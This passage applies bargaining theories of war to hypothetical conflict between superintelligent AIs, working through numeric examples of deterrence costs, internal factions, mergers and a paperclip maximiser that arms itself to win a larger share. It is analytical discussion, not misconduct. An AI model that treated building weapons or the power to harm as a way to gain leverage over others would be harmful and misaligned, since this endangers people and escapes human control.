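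Some evidence from real wars suggests that commitment problems can be harder to resolve than hidden information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve, so hidden information can't easily explain why they continue. Powell also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because, as it became more certain about Hitler's aims, it concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Two AIs with perfect knowledge of each other could also find that neither can rely on any available deal.

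Fearon's theory treats each side as a single agent, and a commenter in the 2017 thread doubted that a superintelligence must be one. Powell shows how internal rivalry can cause a war. Suppose a war would give A's side an even chance of winning 0.8, so that war is worth 0.4 to it, and B would peacefully concede up to 0.6. A's side as a whole gains from a deal. But suppose the faction in charge takes 90% of whatever A's side has, and is certain to stay in charge if A wins a war but has only an even chance of doing so in peacetime. War is then worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to that faction. In peacetime it expects to get 90% half the time and 10% otherwise, which averages to half, so the best deal is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it. The faction therefore prefers war, unless its rivals can bind themselves to share the gains from peace.

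### Paying for the power to harm

Peace can also consume resources if both sides have to stay armed. Suppose two AIs share the resources equally, and each must spend a fraction g of the total in every period to deter the other. Each keeps 0.5 − g. If they fight a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 0.8 per period with no rival left to deter, which is worth 0.4 on average. If g is above 0.1, both prefer to fight. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. A merger is attractive in this case because it avoids both the spending on deterrence and the destruction of war.

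The sceptic in the 2017 thread objected that sharing resources according to the damage each side could do rewards an AI for becoming more dangerous. In the earlier example, a stronger AI could switch off a paperclip maximiser in a war that would destroy 20 of 100 units, and an even split of the 20 units saved by avoiding war gives the paperclip maximiser 10. Suppose the paperclip maximiser spends 5 units on weapons that would raise the destruction to 40. The stronger AI would now get 55 of the remaining 95 units by fighting, and an even split of the 40 units saved leaves it with 75 and the paperclip maximiser with 20, double its earlier share.

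The defender replied that the paperclip maximiser doesn't need to build anything, because the two AIs can take the possibility of an arms race into account when they bargain. If both know what the weapons would achieve, the stronger AI can offer 20 units immediately and keep 80 instead of 75. But this requires the stronger AI to know how dangerous its opponent could become. That is private information too, and the paperclip maximiser has an incentive to exaggerate it. If the stronger AI refuses to believe unproven claims, building the weapons becomes the way to prove them.

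The reply also applies only to AIs that have already met. An AI that expects to bargain with an opponent it hasn't met yet gains by arming beforehand. The stronger AI could discourage this by committing never to offer better terms because of weapons built to improve a bargaining position. It would then have to tell those weapons apart from ordinary defences, and be willing to fight an opponent that had built them anyway.
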